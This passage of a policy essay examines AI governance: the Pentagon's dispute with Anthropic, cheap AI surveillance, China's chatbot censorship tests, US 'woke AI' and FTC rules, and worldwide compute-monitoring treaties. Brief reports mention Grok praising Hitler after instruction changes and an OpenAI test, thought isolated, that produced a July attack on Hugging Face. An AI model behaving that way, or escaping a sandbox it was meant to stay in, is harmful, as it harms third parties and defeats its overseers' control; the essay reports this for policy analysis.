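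Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to refuse a product whose terms it dislikes, as any buyer may. But if the Pentagon cancelled only its own agreement, it might still find Claude, with the same limits attached, inside a targeting system bought from another company. Michael made this point on CNBC on 20 November, when he asked who is in the military's supply chain "besides weapons developers". It is the best reason for doing more than cancelling a contract. Lin noted that Michael's March memo did not mention it and that ordinary procurement rules can already keep out barred subcontractors. The concern can be valid even if officials thought of it late, but it would justify keeping Claude only out of weapons, not out of payroll offices.

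The government's case rests on defence and democratic control. The enforcement argument does not apply, because Anthropic coerced nobody, under either Berlin's or Rothbard's definition of freedom, by declining to sell a service on certain terms.

### What AI changes about surveillance

Anthropic's limit on surveillance matters because it covers some practices that the law allows. Dean Ball explained this gap in the law to the political scientist Yascha Mounk in March. American officials usually need a warrant to tap a phone or put a camera in someone's home. But they can often buy data about the same person from commercial vendors, and analysing data they already hold does not count as surveillance under the relevant national security laws.

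The Supreme Court narrowed this gap in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which generally requires police to get a warrant before they demand a phone's location history from a phone company. Some agencies have argued that the ruling does not apply to data that anyone can buy. The House passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying such data without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it.

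Until recently, the cost of labour protected most people from close government surveillance. Suppose an analyst who costs the government $150,000 a year can maintain files on five people, using purchased records of their movements, spending and contacts. Each file then costs $30,000 a year. Files on about 260 million American adults would cost $7.8 trillion, roughly the entire federal budget. If AI agents could do the same work for $30 a person, the total would fall to $7.8 billion, less than a tenth of what the country spends on intelligence.

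Ball's point does not depend on these figures, which are only illustrative. He imagines a government that goes from a few thousand analysts to millions of automated ones, without any change in the law or in the data it may collect. Such a system could work out who attends a particular mosque, who has started seeing a psychiatrist or which civil servant keeps meeting a journalist. It would also make mistakes. If it wrongly marked one adult in a thousand as suspicious, that would be 260,000 innocent people.

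This is another case of the problem Hammond illustrated with railways and the telegraph, where technology removes a practical limit on government by making the work cheaper. A clause permitting "all lawful uses" would let the military use Claude for any such analysis the law does not forbid. Lin made no finding that the Pentagon was planning mass surveillance, but a republican would still be concerned, because people who could be watched cheaply and secretly already have a reason to be careful.

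### A supplier's refusal as a check on the state

A government that wants to watch millions of people needs help from companies, and they sometimes refuse. Newspapers reported in 2006 that the telephone company Qwest had declined to give the National Security Agency its customers' call records without a court order, while larger companies reportedly handed theirs over. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had not authorised the agency's bulk collection of such records. Until then, judges sitting in secret and the government's lawyers had decided what counted as "lawful". A supplier that insists on its own limit can protect people in the years before an ordinary court rules.

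A company's refusal is a weak check if the government can use another supplier. Qwest's refusal protected only its own customers. Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The availability of other suppliers also weakens the government's complaint about a veto, because Anthropic could withhold its own model but could not stop the military from using a competitor's. The complaint would be much stronger if three or four companies controlled all the capable models and agreed on the same limits.

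Refusal can also work by making public what officials have asked for. Voters and members of Congress learned from this dispute that the Pentagon wanted AI without contractual limits on surveillance, which a company that gave in quietly would not have told them.

But Anthropic wrote the two limits itself, and it could drop them at any time or add a third that most Americans would dislike. Mounk does not want governments to control tools for watching ordinary citizens, or private individuals to control technology with huge consequences for national security, and he doubts that this dilemma has a good answer. Legislation would resolve part of it. If Congress required a warrant for large-scale analysis of purchased data, people would no longer have to rely on a company's voluntary limits, and the Pentagon could not complain that unelected executives had made the rule.

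Until then, much depends on how much a company loses by refusing. Ending the agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, partly because contractors would drop Claude as a precaution. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. The D.C. Circuit doubted that the designation harmed Anthropic's reputation more than an ordinary termination on the same grounds would have, and noted that investors now valued the company at over $900 billion. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing in November.

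Those figures show that Anthropic could survive the measures, most of which Lin had suspended within a month. But a start-up that sold mainly to defence contractors could lose most of its customers in a week, long before any judge ruled, so it would be wise to accept whatever clause the Pentagon proposed. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. If the developers that set limits lose military business and the others keep it, the government will end up with suppliers that do not refuse its requests.

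### How far the courts bound the Pentagon

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, that stopped agencies from carrying out the President's order, the boycott and the designation under § 3252. The fourth premise held in that respect, since one trial judge restrained the President's subordinates during a war. But by then the boycott had been in force for 27 days without any legal basis. Law firms had warned clients to reconsider their links with Anthropic, and some customers had begun to leave. Hegseth never withdrew the post, even after his lawyers conceded that he had no authority for it.

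The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic continued under the other statute after the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of courts managing military procurement during a conflict. Anthropic won against one designation but is still excluded under the other. When an official has two overlapping powers to exclude a company, the company has to defeat both in court to end its exclusion.

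Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Foretek (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question. The government's position is hard to accept because the ruling affects every company that sells software to the government.

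By 20 November the full court had not announced whether it would take the case. That day Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, Michael was saying on television that the September ruling confirmed that Anthropic is "definitely" a risk.

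Judges can enforce the limits that Congress writes, and Lin did so where the statute required an adversary and where no statute authorized what Hegseth did. They protect a company much less when the statute is broad and the court defers to the officials who apply it. The First Amendment should then be the remaining protection, but it depends on proving why officials acted, and careful officials leave less evidence than Hegseth did. A Secretary who wanted to punish a critic could use § 4713, as the D.C. Circuit reads it, and write only about the contract. The government's lawyer would not say yes or no when Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President.

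## Government rules on what AI models may say

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over what the military could do with a model, but governments also try to control what models tell ordinary users. China does this by law for every chatbot open to its public. The United States began in 2025 with the models that federal agencies buy. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed that any company whose model has a hidden ideological slant be treated as deceiving its customers.

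### China's tests before release

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research or internal company use. Providers must uphold "core socialist values". Their models may not generate content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, harms the national image or undermines national unity.

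In an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond quotes similar wording from an earlier draft and links it to the Arab Spring. China's leaders saw how the internet had helped bring down governments, and tightened their own controls. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model can guarantee. Regulators softened this demand in the final measures, asking providers instead to take effective steps to improve accuracy.

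A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register before it opens. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had listed 346 registered services. A technical standard from February 2024 puts numbers on the political demands. It names 31 kinds of risk and sets three tests:

1. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank that covers all 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
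2. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse.
3. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it ought to answer.

To pass the third test, a model has to answer questions about China's political system, history and national heroes in terms that an examiner will accept, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics.

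Hayek wanted rules that people know in advance. China's published pass marks meet that standard only in part, because a developer knows how often its model must satisfy an official but very little about what will satisfy him. Almost any criticism might harm "the national image". Some of the 31 risks, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, concern real victims, but the ban on subversion protects rulers from their critics. A company can in principle challenge an official decision in court, but Chinese courts work under the Communist Party's leadership and cannot strike down a regulation for violating the constitution's promise of free speech.

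Since July 2026 China has had further rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and form an emotional bond with the user. The regulator's draft of December 2025 required providers to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a human take over the conversation when a user threatened suicide. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services. These duties fit the enforcement argument well, because they protect children and lonely people from companies that profit from their attachment. The same draft also required training data to reflect core socialist values, so one regulator would check both whether a companion chatbot is safe for teenagers and whether its politics are acceptable.

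### Measuring political refusals

For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four models from China and five from the United States. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models refused less than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers.

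This gap does not prove that the 2023 measures caused the refusals. Chinese models learn partly from Chinese websites, which had been censored for two decades, so a model could lack the facts without anybody training it to avoid them. Pan and Xu therefore also asked their questions in English, because the English text that models learn from is much less censored. The gap narrowed but did not close, which suggests that developers also made deliberate choices. They may have done so to obey the measures or older internet laws, or to stay out of trouble. Comparing one company's models from before and after August 2023 would provide better evidence. The study does support the broader conclusion that China's system of information control as a whole reaches the users of its chatbots.

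Open-weight models weaken the Chinese government's control over what Chinese AI models say abroad. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions on about 300 subjects that Chinese censors restrict, and published the result. Anyone outside China with the right hardware could run it, but a company that offered it to the Chinese public would break the law.

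### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Its supporters could point to an embarrassing failure by Google's Gemini, which in 2024 had drawn Black and Asian people as German soldiers of 1943, apparently because Google had told it to show diverse people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people while the company fixed the problem.

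The order tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality (Kraus, 2025, *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order*). Truth-seeking means that a model should prioritize accuracy and objectivity and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Neutrality means that it should not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas" (quoted in Government Executive, 2025). The order's only example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). MeriTalk reports that the order blames DEI for "the suppression or distortion of factual information".

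The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the principles into purchasing rules in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to put the principles into their contracts and to let staff report answers that violate them. Vendors comply largely by handing over documents about how they built and tested their models. But agencies should make some of the contract terms a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. The guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

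The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, went further with *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause for all its AI contracts. According to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), the March version let the government suspend a system until the contractor fixed any problem to the government's satisfaction. A contractor that lost its contract for breaking the principles might also have to pay for removing the system.

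Industry objected, and GSA revised the clause in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions, including a cap on removal costs and a requirement that the government give written warning and time to correct the fault before ending a contract. But Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* notes that only the rules on unbiased AI became stricter. Contractors would also be responsible for AI suppliers that have no contract with the government and may not know that it uses their model.

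A government has good reason to want accurate tools. Someone who uses a model to summarise a disability claim needs the summary to be accurate, and the claimant needs this even more. The order's weak point is the word "dogma". The administration illustrated it with DEI, its opponents' programme, and gave no example from its own, so a contractor who wants to be safe will remove one side's assumptions more carefully than the other's. A later president could replace DEI with "climate denial" without changing the rest of the order.

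### The FTC's theory of deception

In the July 2025 order, Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate what models do in the private market. That December, he ordered the FTC to explain how federal law applies to state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The commission published its answer on 1 July 2026, after a 2–0 vote. FTC (2026) and National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* set out a four-step argument.

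1. Consumers reasonably expect an AI system to aim at accurate answers and to do what they ask.
2. A developer may deliberately steer it towards some other goal, such as promoting an ideology, avoiding controversy or reducing its own legal risk.
3. If the developer does not make this clear, it may be deceiving its customers, which Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids.
4. A state law is no excuse for such steering, and federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it.

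A company can protect itself by disclosing the steering, but a line in the terms of service is not enough. The disclosure must "dispel the notion that the system is designed to give the best answer possible". Hardly any company would display that prominently to its users. Most would instead drop any steering the commission seemed to dislike, so the disclosure rule would have much the same effect as a rule about content.

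Part of the theory is ordinary consumer protection. Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* gives the example of a company that lies about its product by promising a neutral chatbot while deliberately steering it towards liberal views. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group that opposes the proposal, agrees that the commission should act against false claims about how well a product works, because such claims can be verified. But Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out that the proposal covers not only claims about a product but also how a developer designs it.

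The commission gives little guidance on where that stops. One of its examples is a developer that distorts a factual answer to correct "historical injustices in the facts". BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* notes that all but one of the examples are hypothetical. The one real case concerned a company that exaggerated its chatbot's ability to replace customer service staff, so it doesn't help a developer decide how a model should describe colonialism.

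Colorado was the commission's main target. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* explains that the state's original AI law required precautions against algorithmic discrimination but did not expressly require companies to build in an ideology. Colorado has since replaced that law. The American Civil Liberties Union argues in a comment to the commission that fairness and accuracy often go together (ACLU 2026). For example, a LinkedIn algorithm recommended men over women because men applied for jobs more aggressively, regardless of qualifications. An engineer who corrects that fault steers the output, in the commission's sense, but also gives employers better recommendations.

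In mid-September the policy was still a proposal. Its supporters included conservative groups. CyberScoop reports that America First Legal, founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, urged the commission to adopt it "in full". The digital rights group EFF asked the commission to withdraw it. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) wrote that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

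### Whether model output is protected speech

The International Center for Law & Economics complained that the commission had largely avoided the question of when a model's answers count as speech under the First Amendment. No appeals court has settled the question. Developers and listeners both have a stake in it, and the listeners' claim may prove stronger.

Developers can argue that they edit a model much as a newspaper edits its pages. OpenAI's published specification, for example, tells ChatGPT to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources and not to help violent extremists. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as protected expression and said that the government may not force private speakers to rebalance public debate. The ACLU thinks the ruling's reasoning covers AI developers. The comparison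 is imperfect because a platform selects posts that people wrote, while a model produces sentences that nobody at the company has read. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wondered whether owners who hand decisions about content to an AI are still expressing anything themselves.

Listeners can have a free-speech claim even if the model has no rights or opinions. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The decision protected American readers, regardless of what rights the foreign senders had. By the same reasoning, an American who wants to read a Chinese model's account of Taiwan, or a left-wing model's account of slavery, could object if the government kept it from him.

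Court rulings so far leave room for both government regulation and free speech. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) and *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), federal trial judges protected political speech made with AI, but the speakers were people who used AI as a tool. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) concerned a chatbot's own words, after a mother sued because her 14-year-old son had formed an attachment to a chatbot and killed himself. Judge Anne Conway declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her ruling.

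Even a broad protection for speech would not cover everything a model does. Rejecting a job applicant, for example, is a decision rather than speech. A federal judge let a man who had been turned down for more than a hundred jobs pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software had screened him.

The government has more freedom to control what AI models say when it buys them than when it regulates them. A tax office may specify what its chatbot should tell taxpayers. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a funding rule that required groups fighting AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for, but could not use it to dictate the views the groups expressed outside the programme. The "woke AI" order is fairly likely to survive a legal challenge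 while it applies only to what agencies buy. The FTC's plan is much less likely to survive one because it would affect every customer.

This distinction is harder to keep in practice, because developers prefer to train one model for everyone. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from federal contracts and would have to spend $150 million on a separate government version. If changing its ordinary model would lose it only $10 million in sales, it will change the model that everybody uses. GSA's revised clause makes this more likely, since it would also apply to suppliers who never chose to sell to the government.

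### Values chosen by companies

Users of a commercial model already depend on somebody else's choice of values. In *The next fight over freedom will run through AI models* (The Blaze, 2026), Donald Kendal of the conservative Heartland Institute argues that if developers build their own assumptions into models that schools, banks and employers use, ideology will become part of society's infrastructure without voters' approval.

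Some evidence supports his worry. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the 30, people saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. The study measured perceptions, and an accurate answer can look slanted to somebody who rejects the facts. But Republican hostility does not easily explain the result, because Democrats also saw the slant, though less strongly.

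The American government had no rule on the political content of models at the time, so the slant probably came from the training data and the companies' choices. The survey came out two months before the "woke AI" order, so it can't show whether the order worked.

A slant of this kind can shift people's political opinions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss political questions with chatbots, some of which had a hidden liberal or conservative bias. Members of both parties who used a biased chatbot moved towards the side it favoured, even when that was the other party's. The experiment measured opinions straight after the conversations, so the effect may fade.

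Owners can also change a model overnight. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. In July, after another change, Grok praised Hitler. A republican theorist would call this power domination even when Grok's answers are good, because users have no say in its instructions.

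However, a user who dislikes Grok can switch to Claude or a downloaded model the same day. Hammond observes that liberal societies leave many intrusive controls to competing private bodies, whose rules would seem draconian if a state imposed them. Switching wouldn't offer the same way out to a user who disagrees with the government about what counts as a dogma, once every developer is trying to satisfy the same officials.

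Westwood and his colleagues give the best answer to this. If nearly all the models lean the same way, switching between them offers little choice, and the market had not fixed that by 2025. A government rule could in principle force some variety, but the American proposals would not, because they set one standard of neutrality for all developers. They would add government control without removing company control, since each company would still write its model's instructions, but with the federal government's reaction in mind.

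As a milder remedy, developers could offer one or more neutral settings and publish the instructions behind each. People saw less slant in the models' answers when the researchers told the models to be neutral. Kendal himself separates rules that enforce an ideology from rules that make companies disclose risks, and he defends a Utah bill of the second kind against the White House. Requiring developers to publish their instructions would raise some of the compelled-speech objections that California's safety law faces, but officials would not have to decide which answer is neutral.

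### Separating safety from opinion

In the United States, some of the officials who investigate AI accidents also want to police bias. The Cato Institute notes that the FTC is investigating OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face while also pursuing its policy on ideological bias. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the White House task force on AI. A company that fears the outcome of a security investigation therefore has a reason to please him on political matters too, even if no official pressures it to.

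The commission is also less independent than it was. Legal 500's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission* (2026) describes *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the Supreme Court ruled on 29 June 2026 that a president may dismiss commissioners at will. The bias proposal appeared two days later. In December only two of the commission's five seats were filled, both by Republicans, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*. Commissioner Mark Meador defends presidential control as democratic because voters choose the president. That argument is respectable for antitrust policy but poor for political speech, where the majority's elected leader is the person most likely to abuse the power.

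Legislators could protect opinion by giving a safety regulator authority over only a closed list of harms. A list alone is not enough, as China's 31 risks show. Each item should describe an injury, or a danger of one, that a judge can recognise without deciding whose politics are right. The EU's Code of Practice names four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The first three meet that test fairly well. The fourth needs a narrower definition, because it could cover both a chatbot that tricks a pensioner out of her savings and one that argues persuasively about immigration.

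TechFreedom (2026), a free-market technology group, points out that when the US Federal Trade Commission banned certain kinds of impersonation in 2024, it left out false statements that have no bearing on a commercial transaction, including political ones. An AI safety law could contain the same exclusion. If the law covers only a fixed list of dangers, it will omit some new danger. Legislators could let the regulator add to the list in an emergency and have each addition lapse after six months unless they confirm it.

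Dividing oversight among separate agencies would also help. The people who test whether a model can design a virus do not need power over advertising or federal contracts, and a developer would have less to fear from displeasing any one agency. But since *Slaughter*, American presidents can more easily direct agencies that are formally separate, so courts have to provide much of the protection.

Ferguson has moved some way towards that. He wants to take the FTC's cases to federal judges instead of its own internal tribunal, because "No man ought to judge his own cause". In March 2026 a federal appeals court had already required this for claims about deceptive advertising. But judges can only decide disputes that reach them, and many companies settle with the FTC to avoid the expense and publicity of a trial. A developer could quietly agree to change its model's answers on race or elections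 as part of such a settlement. To prevent that, a law could require a judge to approve any settlement that changes what a model may say, and let users object before it takes effect.

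## Proposals to monitor computing power and people worldwide

A state can enforce a law against dangerous models only on people within its reach. If the United States banned a certain kind of training, a laboratory elsewhere could still do it, and the resulting model could attack American computers. Some writers therefore propose worldwide oversight. They disagree on whether an authority would have to monitor people or only the specialised chips that frontier AI needs.

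### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody could uninvent it.

In his main example, an atomic bomb can be made from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A real one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Even if a government closed every physics department and confiscated batteries, the secret would leak or somebody would rediscover it. Some of the people who learned it would destroy cities, for ransom, out of hatred or just to see what happened.

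Bostrom's hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless society first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The condition has three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
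2. No mechanism reliably solves global problems when states think their vital interests are at stake.
3. People and states have very varied motives. Many act from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

He sees little hope in changing people's motives, because where one person could cause the disaster, halving the number who want to might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. The remaining options he sees are far more effective policing within states and far stronger international government.

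This is an extreme form of the enforcement argument. The first two premises are about as strong as they could be, because people cannot defend themselves against a neighbour with a home-made nuclear weapon, and courts cannot help after the explosion. The fourth premise is the weak one, because an authority strong enough to prevent every such attack would also be strong enough to ignore the law.

### A camera around every neck

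Bostrom illustrates this kind of policing with an imaginary system called the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software examines the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts, and machines and human supervisors watch the officers.

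Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. The total for 8 billion people would be $1.12 trillion a year. He adds that the system might pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime. The $140 is an assumption about how far the price could fall, and nobody has offered to build the system at that price.

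Suppose the software wrongly flags only one person in a million on any given day. In a population of 8 billion, that would be 8,000 false alarms a day and 2.9 million a year. Someone who lived to 80 would have about a 3% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If there were 8,000 such people and the system caught each of them preparing an attack once a year, officers would see 365 false alarms for every genuine one.

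Officers could clear most of these false alarms quickly. If each took ten minutes, fewer than 200 people working eight-hour shifts could handle all of them worldwide. But at one false alarm per thousand people a day, there would be 8 million daily, and a frightened government might act before officers had checked them. Bostrom expects that after attacks had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

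The false alarms are a smaller loss of freedom than the surveillance itself. Almost 8 billion other people would also be filmed all day, and a republican theorist would call all of them unfree even if no officer ever spoke to them.

Bostrom does not recommend building the system, and he gives no overall verdict on mass surveillance or world government. He considers his hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He warns that mass surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people "more guarded and blandly conventional". He also quotes Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that officials could activate only with a warrant. Officials might obey that rule for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and useful to a later government that wanted to abuse them.

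Tags would also do little to prevent the AI accidents that worry many researchers, because accidents don't require bad intent. If every engineer at OpenAI had worn a tag in July, its camera would have recorded people running a test that they thought was isolated.

### Watching chips instead of people

Frontier AI, unlike Bostrom's imaginary bomb, needs equipment that few people own. The computing used in a training run depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can perform about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. If training uses 40% of that speed and an hour on one chip costs $2, a thousand H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, for about $1.4 million.

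Proposals to monitor compute usually combine four measures:

1. An authority registers advanced chips when they leave the factory and follows them from owner to owner.
2. Owners report any training run above a set number of FLOP.
3. Inspectors visit data centres to count the chips and compare them with the register.
4. Technical checks confirm what the chips have been doing while revealing as little as possible about the work.

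The fourth and least familiar measure comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), in which Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips keep short digital fingerprints of a model at intervals during training. The fingerprints reveal nothing useful about the model. The developer keeps a full record of the training, and an inspector later reruns a few randomly chosen stretches of it on a computer that both sides trust. If the results match the fingerprints, the record is genuine. Sixty such checks would have about a 95% chance of catching a developer that had falsified 5% of the record. But the method cannot detect an unregistered chip, so it depends on the other three measures.

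*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a compute threshold as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk. The authority would use such a threshold to choose whom to examine. Several draft treaties are stricter and use the threshold to define what is illegal. An early example, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), took some of its principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

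### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, thinks that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the institute's plan to stop it, possibly for decades. It sets two thresholds:

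| Size of training run | Rule | Rough cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Under $14,000 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance, then monitoring | $14,000 to $1.4 million |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | Over $1.4 million |

The ban begins at a tenth of the computing power at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk, and a hundredth of California's threshold. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain many of them, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. In the middle band, university researchers would need international permission for projects that cost less than a car.

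Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so people who run downloaded models on home computers would not be inspected. Intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, electricity data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections to find existing chips. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would detect whether they were training a new model or running an old one, so inspectors could visit less often.

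An Executive Council would govern the agreement, starting with the United States and China. Members would pressure countries that stayed out with sanctions and visa bans, and would "disrupt" the development of superintelligence if they had to. Scher and colleagues admit that the plan "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the present course creates more. They also admit that inspections could leak secrets.

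If MIRI is right about the danger, the plan would protect everyone's freedom from a few developers. But the people bound by it would have very little control over it. A Brazilian researcher would need permission under rules made by two foreign governments, one of which isn't accountable even to its own voters. The agreement would also stop independent developers from working on frontier AI, because it would stop all frontier development.

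Chip monitoring would probably not have detected the July attack as it happened, because running a model is permitted and looks much the same whether the model is writing poetry or breaking into a server. The ban on large training runs would have taken effect earlier, by blocking the training of OpenAI's models, which almost certainly needed far more than 10^24 FLOP.

### The falling threshold

A fixed threshold captures less of the danger each year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. *Taking control* (2023), an earlier proposal with the same 10^24 limit, accepts that an international body would have to keep updating its thresholds for this reason.

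If efficiency improves threefold a year and models become dangerous at the level that takes 10^25 FLOP today, reaching that level in five years would take 1/243 (1/3^5) as much computing power. The table keeps the earlier assumptions about chips and also assumes that chips get no faster or cheaper.

| Years from now | FLOP for the same capability | Cost of the training run | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
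| 0 | 10^25 | $14 million | 50 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $4.6 million | 17 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | $510,000 | 22 months |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 | $57,000 | 74 days |

By the fifth year, anyone with 16 chips in a garage could train the dangerous model in eleven weeks. MIRI's rules would still require permission for the run, but no inspector would be monitoring those chips. The authority could lower its limit to four chips and then to one, but with each step, monitoring that began with a few hundred buildings would spread to more universities, hospitals and small firms, and eventually to people who own gaming computers.

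The trend may slow, and the early discoveries may have been the easiest. Defences could also improve over the same five years. But the direction of the trend is a serious problem for the most popular reply to libertarians, which is that there are only a few sites to watch.

MIRI's answer is to restrict scientists' research into more efficient training. If that worked, the limits could stay where they were and most ordinary users would not be monitored. But researchers may need only a whiteboard to discover a better algorithm, so inspectors cannot find such work by counting chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, and they say that the list of forbidden subjects may grow.

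Governments have tried to restrict technical information before. In 1979 the American government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the article eventually appeared. Bostrom quotes its writer, Howard Morland, who argued that letting "a few designated 'experts'" put subjects off-limits protected the people who built the weapons. Restricting AI research could have the same effect. If only government laboratories may study how to make training cheaper, outsiders cannot tell whether the restrictions are still necessary.

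### Senator Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence in the United States and make it national policy to seek similar bans abroad.

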